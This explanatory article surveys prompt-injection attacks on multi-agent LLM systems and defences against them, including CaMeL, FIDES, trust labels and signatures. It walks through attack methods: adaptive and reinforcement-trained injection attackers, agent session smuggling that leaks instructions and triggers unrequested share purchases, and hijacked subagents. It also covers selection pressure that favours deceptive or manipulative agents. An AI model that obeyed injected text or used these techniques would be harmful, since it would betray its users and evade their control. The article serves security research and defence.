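Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that training shapes an agent, but so do developers' and users' choices about which agents to keep, copy or replace. If developers and users choose agents that outperform their rivals, an agent benefits when its rivals do worse, which may favour traits such as deception. Hammond and colleagues also expect agents to exploit each other's weaknesses and so force each other to develop new abilities. This could happen much faster than biological evolution because developers can rewrite prompts and software almost at will.

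They cite a 2021 experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an agent learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. The result supports the idea that manipulation can emerge without instructions, though the agent was not a language model.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language model agents played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Selection can therefore affect models differently, and it does not always make behaviour worse.

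*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda led by Christian Schroeder de Witt, adds that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. A seller's agent that only repeats what sells and a buyer's agent that only looks for a good offer might both pass a safety test that misses what happens when they trade for a year. The agenda covers threats that such systems make possible but that people have not yet widely observed.

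The argument has several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Manipulative versions appear without anyone asking for them.** The evidence is indirect. The agenda cites studies in which language models wrote software with manipulative designs, especially when the prompt stressed business success. Those designs targeted people, not agents.
- **Some manipulative messages win sales.** Bansal and colleagues tested this directly, and it held for GPT-4o and the smaller models.
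- **A message that worked once will work again.** If Huang and colleagues ran each of their 30,000 strategies once, a loss rate of 0.5% would mean about 150 successes against GPT-5. They don't report whether those strategies succeeded when repeated, and some may simply have been lucky.
- **Sellers that keep what works end up manipulating.** The Microsoft market could not test this, because its agents did not learn from earlier sales. If sellers there had copied whatever succeeded, they might mainly have learned to answer faster, since buyers so often took the first proposal.

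### Replies to the argument

In the example, a false claim spreads because it increases sales and doesn't hurt the seller. Most of the replies describe ways to make false claims hurt the seller.

**Reputation.** Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, so that others can recognise it and keep a record of its behaviour. This works best against lies that the customer discovers. A diner who was promised live music and finds none can leave a bad review. Someone who paid $98 instead of $80 may never know they overpaid. Sellers can also invent reviews, and doing so increased the manipulator's payments from GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b.

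**Liability.** If each sale in the example earns $10, an honest message brings in 50 cents on average and a false one 60 cents. An average penalty of more than $1.67 per sale made with the false claim would remove its advantage. If regulators caught only one such sale in a thousand, each penalty would have to be about $1,670. The penalty would also have to affect which messages the software keeps. Software that counts only this week's sales will keep using the false claim even if the seller is fined next year, unless someone intervenes. Hammond and colleagues list how to assign liability among the questions that still need work.

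A platform could check awards before showing them, or hold back all proposals until a deadline so that speed no longer decides the sale. It could also restrict sellers to fixed fields for prices and amenities, which would leave little room for manipulative text. But agents are useful partly because they can ask about things no listing mentions. In an article published by Microsoft, David Rothschild, who worked on the marketplace, describes a trade-off between the safety of tightly constrained agents and the openness of the market, and says he thinks openness is worth fighting for.

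**Repeated dealing.** A coffee roaster who buys from the same farmer every month can respond to a bad deal by switching to another farmer, but this offers little protection to a customer who buys from a seller only once. Microsoft's negotiation benchmark treats each deal as separate, so it can't measure how much repeated dealing helps. *CoffeeBench* (2026) is better suited to this because its two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, all run by language models, trade and exchange messages over several simulated months.

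The last counterargument is that buyers improve too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted prompt injections that redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o, a model from the previous year. Developers can also train agents to negotiate. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) does this with small models in six environments, including Microsoft's marketplace task.

Better buyers would not end the selection, because sellers' software would keep whatever gets past the new defences. Much depends on which side adapts faster. A seller can test new messages every day, while a buyer may have to wait months for a better model. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, so a message that works on one buyer is likely to work on many others, but a single update can also protect them all.

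## 2025 to 2026: Attackers that learn from the agents they probe

Software that keeps whichever sales messages work is already learning from the agents that read them, but only as fast as sales come in. An attacker can do this deliberately and much faster. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach against 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

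### The learning loop

The attacker sends a message, scores the response and uses the score to choose the next message. Suppose the garden centre that wants assistants to recommend tulips sends ten versions of its newsletter. It counts the tulip orders from each version, keeps the best two, writes eight variations on them and sends all ten the following month.

How the attacker scores the responses determines what it can learn from failed attempts. If the garden centre counts only orders, all failed versions get the same score. But if it also learns that one version led an assistant to ask Anna whether she likes tulips, it can build on that version.

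Tests with a fixed list of attacks miss this kind of progress. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, one that marks off part of the prompt with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Lee and Tiwari's marking defence had failed in the same way in 2024.

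These figures show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not what resources that would take. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they don't think a defence should count as secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it.

### Three ways to learn

The simplest learner is a language model that reads its earlier attempts and their scores, then writes a new attempt. Its weights stay the same, so it loses what it has learned when its context is cleared. Some versions explore several lines of attack at once and drop the weakest.

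Evolutionary search keeps a population of attack texts. It deletes those that score badly, changes the others at random or has a language model rewrite them, and then repeats. The surviving texts store what the search has learned. Researchers later used the same method on instructions that spread between agents.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that writes the attacks, so that it produces more texts like those that succeeded. The model can then use what it has learned on new tasks. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of texts and compares each one with the group's average:

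Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rᵢ is the reward for text i, and the model becomes more likely to write texts with a high A. But most injections fail. If one text in a thousand succeeds and each group has eight texts, only about 0.8% of groups contain a success. In nearly all the others, every reward is zero, so no text is better than the average and the model learns nothing.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, avoid this problem with a second model that estimates whether each new text is more likely to work than the best one so far, so two failures can receive different rewards. Their attacker, AutoInject, uses a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and makes at most 260 attempts per task. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and chat tasks with simulated tools.

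On the banking tasks, they also removed parts of the method and tried an evolutionary search:

| How the attacker learned | Success, GPT-4.1-nano | Success, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with comparisons | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Language model using comparisons, no training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Language model with neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |
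| Evolutionary search | not reported | 13.9% |

Against the easier target, many attempts by an untrained model were almost enough. Training made a large difference only with GPT-5-nano.

The evolutionary result is less certain, because Nasr and colleagues had not released their code and Chen, Zhang and Tramèr had to write their own version. On two small open models, evolution did about as well as reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues also used a search to attack Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 21.9% for AutoInject on a set of especially hard tasks. Their search had access to everything the victim wrote, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

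### What a deployed target gives away

An attacker can read a chatbot's whole reply, but may see nothing from an assistant that reads Anna's mail unless it answers, opens a link to the attacker's server or places an order. AutoInject requires feedback on whether the hijack worked, which an attacker can often observe. It can also use feedback on whether the agent finished the user's own task, which an outsider rarely has. With that extra feedback, it found attacks that gave the user little reason for suspicion. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 80% without one.

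Companies can withhold some of the feedback that attackers learn from, such as a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that detect injections and gave their attacker each filter's score, which showed whether its attempts were getting closer to success. It got past three of the filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Keeping a defence's design secret helps less than withholding feedback. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the actions from the two runs. The attacker beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information.

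Every attempt also takes time and costs money. One older method, which adjusts an attack text token by token, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short text. If a service allowed 100 messages a day and each cost one cent, the older method would take seven years and cost $2,560, while AutoInject's 260 attempts would take less than three days and cost $2.60. A rate limit that makes a crude search impractical may therefore barely slow an efficient one.

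Failed attempts leave traces in the logs, and a provider may ban the account that sent them and can use them to improve its defences. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company can imitate techniques it sees in real attacks and train its browser agent to resist them. After the model is updated, some of what the attacker learned no longer applies. An attempt can also fail because the agent is cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted, which the AgentDojo benchmark could not handle, and in a real product the question might alert the user.

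An attacker can avoid most of these limits by practising on another system and sending only the finished text to the target, but success varies widely. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr prepared texts on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models. With one fixed goal on banking tasks, the texts succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On eight pairs of tasks and goals from across the benchmark, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 55.8%. An attacker would have trouble predicting the success rate on a new target.

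### Agent session smuggling

A malicious peer agent has an advantage over a malicious web page because the victim replies to it. Unit 42 demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. In the demonstration, the user's financial assistant sends research questions to a malicious research agent over Google's A2A protocol. Before returning the result, the research agent sends extra messages in the same session, and the financial assistant treats them as part of the job.

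In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on AI market news. The research agent replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its activity log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would show the user only the news summary.

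In the second demonstration, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. This demonstration assumes the attacker already knows which tools the assistant has, perhaps from the first attack.

Because the research agent runs on a language model, it can base each question on the previous answer. Such an attacker learns within a single conversation and needs only a few messages, so a daily limit on messages offers little protection. Unit 42 did not compare its agent with one that follows a fixed script, so it's unclear how much the adaptation contributed. Qiao and colleagues' later test of repeated requests suggests that persistence alone can also help.

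Unit 42 demonstrated both cases on agents it had built and published no success rates. It had not observed the attack in the wild, and Underhill (2025), in *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, also knew of no active exploitation. Unit 42 recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence. It also suggests ending a session when the other agent strays from the original request. That would probably catch the share purchase, but it might miss a question about the user's portfolio, which could look relevant to a market briefing.

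### Attackers trained on a copy of the target

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker also learns from feedback while it is preparing an attack. Before submitting the attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat the process several times.

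In one example, the attacker put a hostile email into a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that the company's human testers had not, but gives no success rate. Outside attackers can't see the agent's hidden reasoning, so they would probably learn more slowly.

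OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the company's next attacker, which trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and finishing their own tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. One early version discovered a kind of fake reasoning much like the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested, and it worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

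OpenAI then recreated a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people attack agents through the material those agents read. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and people did so in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite. Their more than 500 human testers together succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts GPT-Red and the people each had, so part of GPT-Red's lead may come from trying more often.

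Training seems to improve an attacker more than repeated attempts alone do, though. In ten tests of data theft from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 instructed to act as an attacker, and it used fewer tokens. *PISmith* (2026) also trains an attacker with reinforcement learning, using only a pass-or-fail reward from the target.

In the test closest to a live target, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see every tool call. In the attack on the real agent, it then cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

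GPT-Red learned on the copy, with the operator's help. The test shows that an attack learned this way can work on a live agent, but not that an attacker could have learned it by probing the live agent itself. None of the other attackers described here learned by probing a stranger's deployed agent either. Automated campaigns against real code repositories have made many attempts, but that alone doesn't show that the attackers learned from them.

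### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who doesn't learn at all can still benefit from trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic publishes success rates for repeated attacks in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. More recent cards use a different test and give results for one and 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

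| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The reported figures are lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is largest after many attempts. A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of situations and no chance in the rest. The expected success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. This example shows how success rates can level off despite further attempts, though the close match doesn't prove that situations divide this neatly.

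Learning would raise the figures because attackers' later attempts would be better than their earlier ones. The newer test probably provides little evidence of this effect. It uses a collection of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older test that Claude models had almost stopped failing, according to TechFeed. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rate without safeguards is 14 times the 0.5% in the table, though the tasks also differed.

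Companies also use different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of those hidden in material the agent reads. OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train Sol, so the 0.05% figure is weak evidence that Sol would resist a different attacker. Schneier on Security quotes another test, in which Sol failed within 15 attempts 20% of the time.

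An agent's resistance also depends on where it works. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, though it did poorly with a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, Opus 5 could still be vulnerable in about 2% of similar ones.

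Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

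## 2025 to 2026: Limiting what a message can do and recording where it came from

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks. Many of those defences relied on a model or filter to recognise hostile text. Another approach is to assume some hostile text will get through, and to use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do after reading it and record where each piece of text came from.

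### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model can use tools but reads only what the user writes. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose Anna asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then has the controller show $VAR2 to Anna, without ever reading the email itself. Security engineers call this privilege separation, because the part of the system that reads untrusted text can't take sensitive actions.

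The protection fails if free text from the quarantined model reaches the privileged one, since that text may contain the injection. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "invoice" or "newsletter". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake can let untrusted text through. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, including hostile text that somebody has tricked the user into pasting.

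### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the gap with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the planned steps send the document to the attacker.

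The attacker has changed the data flow (which values the steps use) but not the control flow (which steps run). CaMeL protects both. Its planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Its reader, a model without tools, extracts values such as an address. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it.

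Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. An email policy might require a trusted recipient. Bob's address came from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter would ask the user before sending anything.

Separating the models is not enough to stop attacks without policy checking. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 when policy checking was off. In two other successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that ran whichever tool the file named, so the file's contents again determined what the agent did. With policy checking on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

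### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL also fails at many legitimate tasks. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites the original result on the AgentDojo benchmark as provable security on 67% of tasks. Two injections counted as successes in that evaluation. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, in one of them the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark misclassified as an attack.

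Later reruns of CaMeL were less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports 5,581 attack cases, all with MiniMax-M2.7, in which CaMeL stopped the attack but also failed the user's task. In 84% of these, it made at most two tool calls. An agent that stops early is hard to hijack, so a low attack success rate alone is weak evidence of a good defence. Both papers promote rival systems, though, and their adaptations may have made CaMeL perform worse.

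CaMeL also uses more computing power. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of the design for agents that operate a graphical interface. Input tokens rose by 64%, but output tokens rose to about 35 times the original amount because the planner had to write long plans covering the many situations it might encounter on the screen.

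### FIDES and the lowest-trust rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that puts two labels on every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted (integrity), and the other records who may read it (confidentiality).

When an agent combines several inputs, the result inherits the lowest trust among them:

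trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

If trusted emails have a trust value of 1 and untrusted emails have a value of 0, a summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email has a value of 0. Combining sources can also reduce the number of people allowed to read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

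These labels soon restrict an ordinary agent, because one untrusted web page in its context lowers the trust level of everything it does afterwards. FIDES therefore puts untrusted data into variables, as Willison proposed, but leaves trusted data visible to the planner. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner chooses each step after seeing the visible results of the previous one. It can also use a quarantined model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A hostile email can still make the answer wrong, but it can't use a yes or no to pass a new instruction to the planner.

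Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An undefended agent carried out 152 injections, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES carried out 21 without policy checks, because its planner could still look inside the variables, and none with them. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
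|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks and 84% for one with no checks. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

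The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

### A web page, three agents and a payment

Suppose Anna wants to buy a garden bench and has one agent that browses the web, one that keeps her accounts and one that makes payments. The garden centre's page lists the bench at $180. In a review on that page, a stranger claims the shop requires a $40 deposit, payable to a different account.

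| Step | Inputs | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | none | Price, and the review with the account number | Untrusted |
| Browsing agent | Anna's request (trusted), page (untrusted) | Summary with price and deposit | Untrusted |
| Accounts agent | Anna's budget (trusted), summary (untrusted) | List of payments due | Untrusted |
| Payment agent | Anna's payment rules (trusted), list (untrusted) | Request to pay $40 | Untrusted |

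At each step, the agent combines the page's content with something trusted, but this never raises the content's trust label. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the same rule to the whole history of an action, so one untrusted source lowers the trust of everything after it. The harness checks the label before the payment goes through. If the policy allows only trusted payments, the harness stops and asks Anna, and it can show her that the account number came from a review.

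The harness would also stop a genuine deposit. A finer policy can reduce these interruptions by checking each argument separately. If the garden centre's account number comes from Anna's address book, it keeps its trusted label, and the policy might allow an untrusted amount of up to $50. The stranger could then trigger a small payment to the garden centre but couldn't redirect it to another account. The same check would also block payment to a false account number on an invoice.

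### How paraphrase loses the label

By the time the deposit request reaches the payment agent, it may read "Bench order: $40 outstanding", with no sign that it came from a stranger's review. The harness can apply the rule only if it stored the label separately from the text and copied it at every step.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this loss semantic laundering. In its example, a message about a confidential project, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A system that searches for the project's name finds nothing in the last version. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that checking the final wording cannot recover a source that earlier steps discarded.

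Agents also paraphrase their own history whenever the harness condenses a long context. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that, before summarizing, some popular open-source coding agents join the conversation into one text, with a written label in front of each user message or tool result. If a file contains a forged user label, the summary can present the attacker's words as the user's. Four other harnesses avoid this by storing each message's role in a separate field, which text in a file can't change.

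A trusted tool can have the same effect as a paraphrase. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested an attack that falsely claimed a project had moved to a different database. A memory system that gave web content little weight ignored the claim when it came from the web. When the same claim came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the attack succeeded every time. It failed again when the claim kept its original low-trust label. The paper leaves a tracking system to future work, so this result shows what correct labels would achieve but not how to produce them. Giving low-trust sources little weight also made the memory system undervalue true corrections from them.

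*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that the harness set each label by the channel through which the data arrived and never by its content, because attackers control the content and can get past any rule that depends on it. An automatic checker found a three-step example of such an attack, in which an agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. Under the proposed rule, stored text gains authority only if several independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves a specific action. The checker found no violations in the 3,270 states that its model of the system could reach. *PerMIT* (2026) also keeps summaries untrusted by default, but it offers no protection if an attacker compromises the harness that enforces the rule.

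### CaMeL agents in a team

A team of agents can be insecure even if each of them runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They also planted a request in the database to email the data to an outside address.

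The database agent and the orchestrator handled the planted request as untrusted data, so their plans did not change. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent handled this instruction as its user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The notification agent's planner read the hostile text and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering".

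They also prove that the problem is general for teams in which one agent calls another as a tool. If such a team has any tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will lead one agent to put that text into another's instructions. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to pass on a tool's output, and it doesn't show how common such requests are.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction for the receiving planner and a set of variables that the planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their labels when they pass between agents. In Anna's case, the deposit and the account number would reach the payment agent only as variables.

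Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using five models and 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two rates is about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering, so how multi-CaMeL works is stronger evidence for it than the difference in rates. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any CaMeL. The researchers also left the security policies off, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that change only the data.

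On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models may therefore make these defences more practical, but agents can still fail because they sometimes discover that they need an extra step only after seeing a result, when the plan is already fixed.

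### What a signature proves

CaMeL's interpreter can carry labels because it controls both ends of each message. In other systems, the receiving agent first has to know who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. A digital signature can establish both. The sender's harness uses a private key to compute a signature from the exact text. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. An attacker can't imitate a signature by writing similar text, as they could with the sender's name in LLM tagging.

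A valid signature proves only that somebody with the sender's key signed the text. A hijacked agent still passes, as it does with A2A's identity check, because its harness signs whatever the model produces. The tulip recommendation that Anna's assistant sent to Ben's would have passed a signature check. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) adds that a compromised system can sign a record of events that never happened, omit real events that are inconvenient, or give different accounts to different partners.

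Signatures are more useful when the message also carries a record of where its content came from. If Anna's assistant had listed the newsletter among its sources, Ben's harness could have treated the recommendation as untrusted. A count of the agents a message has passed through would also let the harness enforce a hop limit. In both cases, Ben depends on Anna's harness to keep an accurate record.

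### Four defences measured together

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* measured signatures alongside three other defences on its team of six agents, which analysed financial documents. The second defence checked messages at each agent's boundary for the expected format, excessive length and instructions. The third limited each agent to the tools its role requires. The fourth watched for unusual communication, such as a message to an agent that would not normally receive it. The table shows attack success rates by the attacker's route:

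| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

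Signatures worked best on messages between agents, boundary checks on tool output, and the other two defences on attacks through the orchestrator. No single defence worked well on every route, which is a good reason to combine them. The four together added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds.

Some of the numbers are puzzling. Signatures cut attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, which the paper attributes to injected instructions being unable to forge a signature. But one of the attacks in this group comes from a compromised agent, which could sign its own messages. The improvement may come from the provenance record, or from tests in which the attacker had no key. The boundary checks apply to every message that enters or leaves an agent, yet they made no difference to attacks through those messages. The overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences doesn't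 match the table, which gives about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each group.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three models' rates. They refined their attacks against the system prompt's rules but not against the four defences, so an attacker who adapts to the defences would probably do better. The boundary check also raises a false alarm on 2.3% of messages. If these alarms are independent, a task with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

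### Subagents that inherit too much

Limiting tools by role is harder when agents create other agents. Many harnesses let an agent start a subagent for part of a task, and the subagent may inherit its parent's memory and tools. Cai and colleagues tested this in OpenClaw. By default, OpenClaw's subagents can use every tool except those that manage sessions.

In one test, the main agent had a rule to read a certain file whenever a keyword came up. It was then told to create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When someone used the keyword with the subagent, the subagent also read the file, although nobody had given it the rule. An injection in the main agent's context could spread in the same way, without having to copy itself.

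In another test, a subagent set up a disguised program to run whenever the user logged in, and the harness did not stop it. In a third, a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down another subagent because a message told it to. A subagent can also keep hostile text after someone has removed it from the parent's memory, because the subagent works from an earlier copy.

The attacks also worked with five other models, which suggests that the problem is in the harness. Cai and colleagues examined two other harnesses, Hermes and Agent Zero, which give subagents a prepared prompt instead of the parent's full context. This limits what a subagent inherits, but neither harness enforces a list of permitted tools for each role.

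Cai and colleagues propose a capability registry, a central list of what each agent may do. When an agent creates a subagent, it registers the tools the subagent's role requires. It can't grant tools it doesn't have itself, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. Software outside the model checks the registry before every tool call, so the joke-telling agent couldn't run programs no matter what it read. Only an agent's parent could shut it down without further approval.

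Two more measures deal with memory. The subagent receives only the parts of its parent's memory that its role requires, and a shared log records later corrections. Before acting on something it inherited, the subagent checks the log to see whether the parent has withdrawn it.

The paper explains how these measures would stop each attack but does not measure how well they work in use. Choosing the right parts of memory also depends on accurate labels, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. The registry limits which tools an agent can use, but even a perfect registry wouldn't stop the $40 deposit, because a payment agent must be able to make payments. The trust label limits which information may trigger a tool.

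### Policies that somebody has to write

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted and which actions need trusted data. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, because users must write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, writes that he is nervous about anything that makes end users think about security policies.

A strict policy produces many approval requests, and people who see many of them start to approve everything. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. If Anna's harness asks her about every payment that depends on a web page, she may approve the $40 deposit out of habit. Policies that accept low-risk actions automatically would help, but an attacker can then target those actions. CaMeL's policies also check only one moment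 at a time, as *CaMeLoT* points out, so a policy that accepts payments of up to $50 may accept ten in a row.

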